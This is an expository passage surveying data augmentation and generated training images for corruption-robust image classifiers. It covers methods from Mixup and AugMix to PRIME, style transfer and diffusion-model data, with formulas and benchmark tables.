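The most common operations are geometric. ImageNet training has long combined random crops with mirror images. Rotations, shifts and shears (which slant the picture) imitate changes in the position of the camera. Colour operations vary brightness, contrast and saturation. They also include solarising, which inverts every pixel above a threshold, and posterising, which reduces the number of distinct shades. Training software can also apply blur or noise, sometimes only to a patch of the image.

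Erasing operations such as Cutout keep the network from depending on a single part of the object, such as a dog's face. This helps on ordinary images but does little for corrupted ones. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested Cutout on four networks. On average, it lowered the error on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set from 5.4% to 4.9%, but raised it from 29.0% to 30.2% on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. An image with a missing square is still sharp everywhere else, so training on it doesn't expose the network to blur or noise.

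Mixup blends two training images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ,

with λ picked at random between 0 and 1. Take λ = 0.7, a lighthouse and a parachute. Where the lighthouse photograph has a pixel value of 200 and the parachute photograph has 100, the blend has 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The target label is 70% lighthouse and 30% parachute. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the network's loss on this image is

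−0.7 ln p(lighthouse) − 0.3 ln p(parachute).

A prediction of 70% and 30% gives a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible, while a prediction of 99% and 1% gives 1.39. Mixup therefore discourages extreme confidence and makes predictions change gradually from one image to another.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and weights the labels by area, so a rectangle covering 30% of the lighthouse image would give the same 70/30 label. On CIFAR-10-C, Mixup lowered the average error from 29.0% to 23.5%, while CutMix raised it to 30.3%. This is probably because Mixup fades the whole picture and lays clutter over it, much as bad weather does, whereas CutMix leaves every pixel as sharp as before.

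Wang and colleagues describe several refinements. SmoothMix softens the edges where two images meet, because a network can learn to exploit a hard edge. PuzzleMix selects the most informative patches of both images, which lowers the risk of pasting background over the object. LISA can blend images that share a label but come from different domains, such as a waterbird over water and a waterbird over land, so that the background no longer helps predict the label. Targeted augmentation copies the object itself onto other backgrounds. Unlike a random crop, the last two methods require knowing the domain of each image or the outline of each object.

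### Blur and fog that depend on distance

Most of these operations treat a photograph as a flat sheet of pixels. Real fog is thicker in front of distant objects, and a camera focused on a nearby face blurs the street behind it. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the depth of each pixel to imitate such effects. For fog, they take the standard optical model:

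foggy pixel = q × clean pixel + (1 − q) × A,  q = exp(−βd),

where d is the distance to the object, β the thickness of the fog and A the colour of the scattered light. This is again a blend, but with plain grey light instead of a second photograph, and with a weight that depends on distance.

Suppose β is 0.1 per metre, and a dark door with brightness 0.2 stands in a pale wall with brightness 0.6. At 5 metres, q is 0.61 and the difference between door and wall shrinks from 0.4 to 0.24. At 30 metres, q is 0.05 and the difference is 0.02, so the door is almost invisible. A uniform fog filter would fade the door equally at both distances.

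ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimate depth with a neural network, MiDaS. Simulating a camera's depth of field adds a modest amount of computing time, taking 0.87 seconds for 128 images, against 0.54 seconds for ordinary blur. Kar and colleagues report that training on depth-aware blur and lighting makes networks more robust to realistic distortions. But their main experiments use networks that estimate depth and surface orientation, so the size of the benefit for classifiers is less certain.

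### Searching for the best operations

With a dozen or more operations, each at many strengths, choosing by hand becomes guesswork. AutoAugment turned the choice into a search. Its "policy" contains five sub-policies, and each of these applies two operations in a row. Every operation has one of 16 types, one of 10 strengths and one of 11 probabilities of being used, so there are

(16 × 10 × 11)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10³²

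possible policies. The search runs in a loop:

1. A small neural network, the controller, proposes a policy.
2. A second network trains from scratch on images altered by that policy.
3. Its accuracy on held-out images becomes the controller's reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the controller so that successful choices become more likely.
4. After about 15,000 proposals, the five best policies are merged into one with 25 sub-policies.

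Cubuk and colleagues limited the computation by running the search with a small network on 4,000 images from CIFAR-10 or 6,000 from ImageNet, but it still took 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. The policy found for ImageNet raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%. The search tended to select colour changes for photographs, and shears and inverted colours for house numbers, which fits the earlier point that safe transformations depend on the task.

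Cubuk and colleagues also checked whether the search was necessary. On CIFAR-10, one network had an error of 2.6% with the policy they found, 3.0% when they randomised its strengths and probabilities, and 3.1% with entirely random policies. Cutout, which AutoAugment includes, also gave 3.1% on its own, so the random policies seem to have added nothing.

Later work makes the search look much less valuable. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced it to choosing two numbers, N and M. The method applies N operations in a row, each picked at random from 14, and all with the same strength M. Trying a handful of values for each number was enough to match AutoAugment's 77.6% on ResNet-50. On EfficientNet-B7, a much larger network, RandAugment reached 85.0%, against 84.4% for AutoAugment and 84.0% for standard augmentation.

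On CIFAR-10, the best distortion strength increased with the size of the network and the training set. A search that uses a small network and few images will therefore settle on distortions that are too weak for the final network, which may explain the advantage on the larger network. The effect of training-set size is surprising, because small datasets usually need more protection against overfitting. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strongly distorting only a few images may obscure the signal.

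*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) drops the search and gives each image one random operation at one random strength. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.2% for standard augmentation and 77.6% for both AutoAugment and RandAugment. The paper estimates that AutoAugment's search takes 40 to 800 times as much compute as training the final network, and RandAugment's takes 4 to 80 times as much. Part of TrivialAugment's advantage may come from its wider range of strengths. Still, a method with nothing to tune did at least as well as policies fitted to the data, which suggests that variety matters more than finding exactly the right operations.

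### AugMix: chains, blends and consistent answers

The search methods aim to improve ordinary accuracy, while Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues designed AugMix to improve robustness to corruptions. Their design addresses two problems. Networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on, so the distortions must vary. But applying many operations in a row, the obvious way to add variety, soon makes images unrecognisable.

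AugMix gets variety by blending. It starts three chains from the same image, each with one to three random operations such as a rotation followed by posterising. It then averages the three results with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that sum to 1, and blends that average with the original:

x_aug = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃),

where m is a random number between 0 and 1. With m = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final image is 40% original, and the chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Even if one chain ruins its copy, the object usually remains visible.

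The second ingredient is a consistency loss. AugMix makes two altered versions of each image and compares the network's predicted probabilities for the original, p₀, with those for the altered versions, p₁ and p₂. If M is the average of the three predictions, the loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the weight of this comparison. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three versions. M is then 0.7, and the bracketed term, divided by three, is 0.19. If all three predictions agree, it is zero. The label y is used only with the original image. The altered versions only have to receive similar predictions, which is a milder requirement than the general objective imposes when an operation has altered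 the image too much.

Tests on CIFAR-10-C show how much each ingredient contributes. A Wide ResNet had an error of 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with random chains alone. Adding the consistency loss to the chains lowered the error to 14.7%, adding blending instead lowered it to 13.1%, and adding both lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety of the random chains, the simplest ingredient. More blending isn't always better, since adding Mixup to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%.

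On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues had removed every operation that resembles an ImageNet-C corruption, including changes of contrast and brightness. Error still fell from 79 to 58 on contrast and from 84 to 66 on motion blur. AutoAugment, without those operations, reached an mCE of 72.7.

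### Distorted networks, random functions and learned noise

AugMix still depends on a short list of operations from an image-editing library. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced a richer source of distortions, DeepAugment, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It passes each training image through a network that outputs another image. They used two such networks, one that compresses and rebuilds pictures and one that enlarges them. Both normally return something close to their input, but DeepAugment alters them by setting some weights to zero, flipping the signs of others or blurring the signals between layers. The output still shows the lighthouse, but with strange textures, smears or colours.

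DeepAugment trains the classifier on the original images together with one distorted copy from each network. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C to 60.4, and to 53.6 when combined with AugMix. On the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R, DeepAugment alone reduced the error from 63.9% to 57.8%. But it offers little control or explanation, because nobody can predict how a given interference with a network will change a picture.

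Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, tried to get the same variety from three simple mathematical operations:

- A random filter replaces each pixel with a random weighted sum of its neighbours, centred on the original value.
- A random displacement shifts pixels by small, smoothly varying distances, as if the picture were printed on rubber.
- A random colour map changes each pixel value x to x + Σ βₙ sin(πnx), where the βₙ are random numbers.

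For each operation, Modas and colleagues fix the average strength and the smoothness, then choose the highest-entropy (least predictable) distribution that meets those conditions. For the filter, this gives independent Gaussian random numbers. PRIME then chains and blends the operations as AugMix does.

They measured the contribution of each operation by training a small network, ResNet-18, on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

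| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 88.0 |
| Random filters | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 64.1 | 87.3 |
| Random displacements | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 87.0 |
| Random colour maps | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 59.9 | 86.9 |
| All three | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 | 87.1 |

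Colour maps raise accuracy on noisy images by 40 points, although PRIME never adds noise. This is because PRIME uses values of n up to about 500 in the formula. For n = 250, adjacent brightness levels such as 125/255 and 126/255 give sines of about +0.99 and −1.00. One pixel becomes brighter and its almost identical neighbour darker, so a smooth sky turns grainy.

PRIME lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C to 57.5, and to 51.3 when combined with DeepAugment. It seems to do well partly because its images happen to look like the test images. Modas and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 training images, then used a separate network's features to measure the distance from each ImageNet-C version of an image to the nearest altered version of the same image. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for the unaltered image, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. These results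 don't show how much PRIME helps with corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C.

Augmentation can also work with a fixed set of altered copies. In the same 100-class setting, accuracy on corrupted images was 65% with one stored PRIME copy of each image, 67.2% with four, and 68.8% with new copies generated in every training pass. PRIME is fast enough to run during training, which then takes 1.27 times as long as standard training.

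The simplest alternative is to add noise to the training images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that adding Gaussian noise, or speckle noise (which is proportional to each pixel's brightness), matched the best ImageNet-C results of the time for ResNet-50 if its strength was carefully tuned. The noise also helped against corruptions that were not in the training data.

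They then let the noise adapt to the classifier. A noise generator learns the distribution of pixel noise that causes the most errors, while the classifier learns to withstand it:

min over θ, max over φ, of E L(h(x + δ), y),

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, φ for the parameters of the noise distribution and δ for noise drawn from it. The noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at the others, unlike the tailored pattern of an adversarial example. This improved the results further. Gaussian noise is itself one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, however, so a full mCE partly rewards such training for practising on the test.

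### Results with the same network

The next table shows ImageNet-C results for ResNet-50 from two comparisons. Modas and colleagues combined their own results for PRIME with those of published networks. Yang and colleagues retrained the network with each method for 90 passes, using standard PyTorch software. Each cell gives clean accuracy in per cent, then mCE (lower is better).

| Training | Modas and colleagues (2021) | Yang and colleagues (2026) |
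|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 / 76.7 | 75.7 / 76.7 |
| CutMix | – | 76.9 / 76.9 |
| Random erasing | – | 76.4 / 76.6 |
| RandAugment | – | 76.5 / 73.7 |
| AutoAugment | – | 76.4 / 73.2 |
| Mixup | – | 76.7 / 71.7 |
| TrivialAugment | – | 76.7 / 70.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 / 65.3 | 76.2 / 72.8 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 / 60.4 | – |
| PRIME | 77.0 / 57.5 | – |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8 / 53.6 | – |
| DeepAugment + PRIME | 75.5 / 51.3 | – |

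CutMix and erasing improve clean accuracy but leave mCE unchanged, as they did on CIFAR-10-C. The general-purpose methods lower mCE by three to six points. Methods designed for corruptions lower it by up to 19 points when used alone and by 25 when combined.

AugMix scores very differently in the two columns, even though standard training scores 76.7 in both. The first column's version includes the consistency loss. PyTorch's standard AugMix module only produces the images, so Yang and colleagues' network was probably trained without that loss, and for fewer passes than the 180 in the original experiments. A method's name alone is therefore a poor guide to how robust a network will be. The results for AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment are also somewhat weaker evidence of robustness, because these methods usually include changes to brightness and contrast, which ImageNet-C tests.

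Current training recipes combine several of these methods. Yang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained for 600 passes with TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and erasing. It had a clean accuracy of 80.7% and an mCE of 66.5. PRIME's network is less accurate on clean images but has a much lower mCE, so tuning a recipe for clean accuracy doesn't replace augmentation aimed at corruptions. ConvNeXt-Base, a larger and newer network trained with a similar recipe, reached a clean accuracy of 84.0% and an mCE of 53.6.

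### Losses behind a better average

Stronger augmentation can reduce accuracy on clean images, though it doesn't always. When Modas and colleagues gradually increased the strength of PRIME's operations, accuracy rose on corrupted images and fell on clean ones. Past a certain strength, both declined slightly. On the 100-class version of ImageNet, the full method gained 22 points on corrupted images and lost two on clean ones. On the full dataset, it gained on both.

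Mixup can also worsen calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues found that on clean CIFAR-10 images, the typical gap between the two was 5.7 percentage points with standard training, 13.9 with Mixup and 3.6 with AugMix. A Mixup network is probably underconfident on ordinary photographs because it was trained on answers like "70% lighthouse". On corrupted images, where standard networks are far too confident, Mixup reduced the gap from 23.0 to 11.4 points, and AugMix reduced it to 8.5.

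Even a transformation that never changes the label can lower accuracy if the test images don't require the invariance. Rotating a photograph of an aeroplane doesn't change which model it shows, for example, but few photographs show aeroplanes on their side. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) trained networks from scratch on nine datasets and found that random quarter turns lowered average accuracy by 7.7 points. Accuracy on aircraft models fell from 29.1% to 16.0%. Building the same rotation symmetry into the network's layers instead raised average accuracy by 10.3 points over the plain network, but after pretraining on ImageNet the plain network was ahead by 2.8 points.

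An average over corruptions can also hide a weakness. The 600-pass ResNet-50 scored 46 on brightness changes but 81 on pixelated images, where lower is better. The score on pixelated images was slightly worse than the 77 that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured for standard training in 2019.

Augmentation can also harm individual classes with little effect on average accuracy. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) found that adding random crops to a ResNet-50's training lowered its accuracy on the ImageNet class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. ImageNet's test set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so this 22-point loss lowers the overall score by only 0.022 points, and anyone who chooses crop strength by average accuracy will not notice it.

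Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, re-examined the classes that augmentation seemed to harm, using more careful labels that allow several correct answers per image. Many of the apparent losses in accuracy disappeared. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, often appeared together in one picture, or differed only in fine details, and augmentation made the network more likely to predict a closely related class instead. If a photograph could fairly be labelled either "laptop" or "notebook", this shift changes the score without making the answer worse.

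Other losses in accuracy came from real confusions between classes. Kirichenko and colleagues addressed these by adjusting the augmentation class by class, which improved accuracy on the affected classes. The adjustment requires per-class accuracy on held-out images, and rare classes may have too few images to estimate it reliably.

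## The case for generated images: simulation, style transfer and diffusion models

Augmentation can only rework what a photograph already shows. Rotating or recolouring a picture of a chair taken from the front doesn't reveal its back, and blurring a picture of a clean road sign doesn't show the sign covered in snow. Supporters of generated images propose making the missing pictures with a simulator, a style-transfer network or a generative model. The user chooses the class before generating the picture, so nobody has to label it afterwards.

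Let s stand for the circumstances of a picture, such as its background, weather and viewpoint. Collected photographs follow

P(x, y) = Σₛ P(y) P(s|y) P(x|y, s),

where P(s|y) is the frequency of circumstances s in class y. In the Waterbirds data, waterbirds rarely appear on land, so a network can learn to rely on the water. With a generator, an engineer can replace P(s|y) with frequencies q(s) that are the same for every class, and the background then stops predicting the label. The catch is that the generator has to sample from something close to the real P(x|y, s). Most disagreements about generated images are about how close it gets.

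### Simulation

A simulator computes a picture from three-dimensional models of objects, lights and a camera. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) argues that game engines such as Unreal Engine can produce almost endless images this way, including images of situations that haven't been seen before.

Simulated pictures tend to look artificial, however, and a network trained on one carefully built kitchen may come to depend on its lighting and plastic-looking surfaces. Domain randomisation, which Tobin and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives up realism and randomises the textures, lights, camera positions and clutter in every picture. A mug may have purple stripes in one image and look like marble in the next, so only its shape predicts "mug". As with the linear classifier in the previous section, randomly varying a feature makes the model rely on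 it less. If the variation is wide enough, a real kitchen is one more variation to the network. But someone has to decide what varies, and random colours won't help with office chairs if every simulated chair has four legs.

*SynGallery* (2026) uses rendering to help models recognize individual paintings. It takes studio photographs from a catalogue and renders each painting from several viewpoints in a virtual gallery. Training on 12,403 renders alone gave a global average precision of 73.5, compared with 67.2 for the same number of studio photographs. This metric rewards a model for being right where it is most confident. The renders were made from the same photographs, so the improvement must come from what the renderer added, such as the viewpoints. A model fine-tuned only on renders fell behind when the test included other objects, such as busts, because the renders contained none.

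### Style transfer

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture, usually a painting. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, use a fast version of it. An encoder turns both pictures into stacks of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern occurs at each position. For every map, the method computes

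σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s),

where c is the photograph's map, s is now the painting's map, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions. A decoder then turns the new maps back into a picture.

The fraction is the same standardisation that removed changes of exposure, applied to features instead of pixels. Suppose a map that responds to fine stripes has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in the photograph, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 in the painting. A position with the value 8 is two standard deviations above the photograph's mean, so its new value is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The picture keeps its layout, because that position is still the stripiest part, but its texture changes, because the picture as a whole is now as stripy as the painting.

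In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to build Stylized-ImageNet, a repainted copy of ImageNet. They were concerned that convolutional networks recognise objects more by texture than by shape, and so might mistake a cat with elephant skin for an elephant. When every training picture has the texture of a random painting, texture no longer predicts the label and the network has to use shape. Siedel and colleagues explain that this training also helps networks handle corrupted images. A plausible reason is that noise and blur destroy fine texture well before they destroy outlines.

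Siedel and colleagues choose styles from 1,000 paintings afresh during training, whereas Stylized-ImageNet was a fixed set of images. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, stylisation alone raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on corrupted images from 48.8% to 62.3%, and its clean accuracy from 77.4% to 78.9%. TrivialAugment, which needs no second network, did better, with 65.9% on corrupted images and 81.9% on clean ones. Combining the two raised accuracy on corrupted images to 70.1%, so stylisation contributes something that TrivialAugment's operations lack.

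### Learned snow and rain

Convincing snow is hard to program, but a network can learn to add it from example images. The result is a function G(x, z) that takes a clean picture x and a vector z, which controls the appearance of the snow. The classifier h then trains to minimise

E [ max over z of L(h(G(x, z)), y) ].

This resembles the objective for adversarial examples, except that the search covers only different kinds of snow, not arbitrary changes to the pixels.

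Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared three ways of handling the maximum: taking one random z, the worst of ten random ones, or a z improved by ten gradient steps. They trained a small network on 19,610 clean pictures of traffic signs in 14 classes, then tested it on signs in snow and rain at five levels of severity.

In the heaviest snow, all three versions kept about 76% accuracy, while accuracy fell below 70% with standard training and to about 55% with AugMix. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 percentage points with learned snow and 30 or more with the other two.

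Rain was harder, and at the highest severity accuracy was 57.9% with standard training, 29.7% with AugMix, 59.2% with random learned rain and 62.8% with the gradient search. The random version gained only 1.3 points over standard training, although its confidence was much better calibrated. Training on milder rain raised accuracy even on the heaviest test images, to 66.1% for the random version and 70.2% for the gradient search. Perhaps the strongest generated rain obscured the signs so much that the labels no longer matched anything visible.

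The gradient search runs ten iterations per batch, while a random z needs only one pass through G. Their results in heavy snow did not differ significantly, so random weather seems a sensible default unless the gradient search's extra points in rain justify the added computation.

AugMix's poor result should be discounted somewhat, because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran it without its consistency loss and because it had no information about snow or rain, whereas the weather model had learned from them. The shift is also synthetic, since the dataset applies its weather at fixed severities. The experiment is good evidence that learning a known nuisance helps a model handle it, at least for a small network on one dataset.

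### From a prompt to a training set

A text-to-image diffusion model can attempt almost anything that a caption describes. In training, it receives photographs mixed with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where x₀ is the photograph and aₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. A network learns to predict the noise from xₜ and the caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Most systems also exaggerate the influence of the caption:

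ε̂ = ε(xₜ) + w [ε(xₜ, caption) − ε(xₜ)].

With w = 1 the caption has its normal influence. A larger w gives cleaner, more typical pictures, but also makes them more alike.

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, describe a representative way to turn such a model into a source of training data:

1. A language model writes many captions for each class. For "rose", one might be "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom".
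2. The generator makes pictures from the captions, and each picture takes its class name as its label.
3. CLIP scores how well each picture matches its class name, and the 30% with the best scores in each class form the training set.

Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, found that Google's Imagen produced a very poor training set when prompted with short class names, because a name can refer to several things and Imagen's usual high guidance weight (w) reduces variety. They fine-tuned Imagen on ImageNet's own training photographs and lowered w to between 1 and 1.25. A ResNet-50 trained only on the resulting images reached 69.2% accuracy on real test photographs, compared with 73.1% for one trained on real images.

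Adding 1.2 million generated images to the real ones helped all twelve classifiers they tried, by between 0.3 and 1.8 points. More was not better, though, as ResNet-50's accuracy shows:

| Generated images added (millions) | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76.4 | 78.1 | 77.5 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 73.7 |

Azizi and colleagues suspect a bias in the generator, which would matter more as real photographs become a smaller share of the training set. All these scores come from the ordinary ImageNet test set, so they don't show whether the classifiers became more robust.

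In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2023) replaced all of ImageNet's training photographs with images that Stable Diffusion generated from the class names. They then tested how well the trained network's features worked for classes outside ImageNet, which they divided into five groups by distance from ImageNet's classes. In the nearest group, the network reached 65.7% accuracy, against 67.8% for a standard network trained on photographs. In the farthest group, it reached 52.4%, against 52.0% for the standard network. The generated images were evidently good enough to teach general visual features.

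*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that better image generators mostly make worse training sets. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs scored 73.0% on real test images. The score was 45.5% when the network was trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 28.2% with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 19.3% with Flux-dev and 9.9% with Qwen. Yet the Flux and Qwen classifiers were 95.5% and 97.9% accurate on unseen pictures from their own generators. The classes seem to be much easier to tell apart in these pictures than in real life, so a network can rely on shortcuts.

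Testing a classifier on generated images is no substitute for testing it on real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates this with a classifier trained on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Networks easily tell the two apart, so a classifier can be right on generated images and wrong on real ones, and tests that use only generated images would miss the errors.

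### Repainting the generated images

If a generator produces good shapes but slightly wrong textures, style transfer might fix its images by replacing the textures. Siedel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4 / 48.8 | 62.0 / 24.6 |
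| Generated images | 80.3 / 52.0 | 73.4 / 33.7 |
| Stylisation | 78.9 / 62.3 | 64.2 / 34.8 |
| Generated images + stylisation | 81.3 / 63.7 | 73.1 / 39.2 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 / 65.9 | 68.0 / 39.4 |
| TrivialAugment + generated images | 82.3 / 67.1 | 73.7 / 45.6 |
| TrivialAugment + stylisation | 82.1 / 70.1 | 68.1 / 44.4 |
| All three | 82.4 / 71.6 | 73.1 / 48.0 |

On CIFAR-100, generated images alone improve accuracy on corrupted images only slightly, and adding them to the other two methods gains only 1.5 points. They help far more on TinyImageNet, but the generator used there was trained on full ImageNet, which contains many more photographs of the same classes. Part of the gain probably comes from those extra photographs.

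Stylising generated images makes them less realistic by the usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of features from real and generated images. On CIFAR-100, stylising half of the generated images raised the FID from 3.3 to 13.1, but that proportion also gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images. FID is therefore a poor guide to how useful generated images are for training.

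Siedel and colleagues also found that all the top models for adversarial robustness on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, used generated images, while the top models for corruptions used only rule-based augmentation. With longer training and some added noise and erasing, their method reached 74.9% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, compared with 72.8% for the previous leader, NoisyMix, when trained for the same length of time. Stylisation made each pass through the training data take 2.7 times as long.

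### Why not use the original photographs?

A diffusion model learned from real photographs, so perhaps one should train on those. Let D be the generator's training images, S the pictures it makes, and T whatever a classifier needs to know about the task. If S depends on T only through D, then

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; D),

the same inequality that limits preprocessing. Earlier studies had nevertheless found that generated images beat real ones. Geng and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the generated images targeted the task while the real ones were a general collection.

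As a control, Geng and colleagues searched LAION-2B, the public collection of two billion captioned web images on which the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was trained. For each task, they retrieved images whose captions contained a class name or whose CLIP features were close to it, and removed copies of test images. They put the retrieved and generated images through the same CLIP filter, then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on each set.

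The clearest results come from a task that involved classifying about 100 aircraft models. A linear probe on the original CLIP model scored 64.9%. Fine-tuning CLIP on 139,000 generated images raised the score to 68.7%, while fine-tuning it on 139,000 retrieved images raised the score to 82.7%. Matching the results from 15,000 retrieved images took 500,000 generated ones. Retrieved images did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks, and adding generated aircraft images to the retrieved ones lowered accuracy.

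To find out why, they added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. At moderate noise levels, this keeps an aircraft's engines and wheels in place but adds the generator's typical flaws. Training on these pictures worked less well than training on the untouched photographs, so the flaws do hurt training. It still worked much better than training on fully generated pictures, which often had the wrong number of engines, so the generator's main problem on this task was drawing the aircraft incorrectly.

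Geng and colleagues also cite earlier work with ResNets trained from scratch. When real training images were scarce, retrieved images beat generated ones, even after the generator was fine-tuned. With all of ImageNet available, the two performed about equally well.

Supporters reply that retrieval is impossible when the generator's training data is private, as it often is for medical images. They add that a generator may combine things that its training images show only separately, such as a familiar animal in unfamiliar weather. Geng and colleagues suggest generating such combinations as a next step, because they may offer something that retrieval can't. The inequality doesn't apply to a simulator in the same way, because its information about perspective and light doesn't come from D. In *SynGallery*, for example, renders beat the photographs they came from. Finally, Geng and colleagues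 measured ordinary accuracy and left robustness to others, so their result doesn't settle the question for shifted images.

### Choosing among generated images

Work from 2026 suggests that many earlier experiments used generated images badly. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, argue that generators produce too many typical pictures of each class. Within a class, they call a real photograph typical if it is the nearest neighbour of at least one other photograph in feature space. About half of the photographs qualify. They then score each generated picture g against a real photograph r:

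(1 − α) cos(g, r) − α cos(a − r, g − r),

where all letters stand for feature vectors, and a is the class average for a typical r, or the nearest typical photograph for any other r. The first term rewards pictures that resemble the real photograph. The second rewards those that differ from it in the direction away from the typical case. With α = 0.5, both count equally.

The experiment tested the method with a generator trained on ImageNet, adding three million generated images to the real ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the ordinary test set.

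| Pictures added | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 69.3 |
| Best CLIP match | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| Random choice | 73.5 | 72.1 |
| Selected by the new score | 74.0 | 73.3 |

The selected images also gave the best results under shift, including on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C. But for ViT-B/16, a transformer, most of the gain came from adding generated images, whether or not they were selected, and selection added half a point. This generator was trained only on photographs that the classifier already had, so extra photographs can't explain the gain. Extra training might explain it if the larger sets also meant more training steps.

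The CLIP filter did worse than random selection because it favours typical images. Geng and colleagues had used a similar filter, so a better one might have narrowed the gap they found, though on the aircraft task that gap was 14 points.

Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, learn the selection instead. A small network gives each training image a weight, which rises or falls according to whether the image helps on a few labelled images from the target conditions. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training image i, and γ the gradient on the target images, the change in its weight wᵢ is proportional to

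γ·gᵢ − Σₖ pₖ γ·gₖ,

where pₖ is image k's share of the total weight. An image gains weight if it pushes the classifier in the right direction more than the current weighted average does. A few images tend to take over, which makes training unstable, and large batches of 1,024 images reduce the problem.

Du and colleagues' method raised average accuracy across four benchmarks with shifted test sets from 68.3% to 73.8%, and accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.1% to 81.8%. With only five labelled target images per class, the gain on three of the benchmarks was 3.7 points. They compared the method with training on all the real and generated images together. Because the method reweights both kinds of image, some of the improvement on Waterbirds may come from giving more weight to the few real waterbirds on land.

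No study has compared images chosen by either selection method with retrieved photographs under a natural shift, and that comparison would settle the matter. It would require a generator with public training data, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and real test images from new conditions, such as the unfamiliar camera traps in iWildCam. Networks of the same design would train for the same number of steps on the task's own photographs, either alone or with a fixed number of added images, which would be retrieved, generated or a mixture of the two. The same selection method, tuned on the same few real images, would have to choose both the retrieved and the generated images.

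The experimenters would then sort the test images by how many similar photographs the public collection contains. If generated images work better than retrieved ones only where there are few similar photographs, generators are useful for combining familiar things in new ways. If retrieved images work better even there, diffusion models are worth using only for tasks where nobody can access the original photographs. The experiment should also include simulated images, because a renderer can supply viewpoints that no photograph in the collection shows.

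## The case for zero-shot models: training on web images and leaving out the target task

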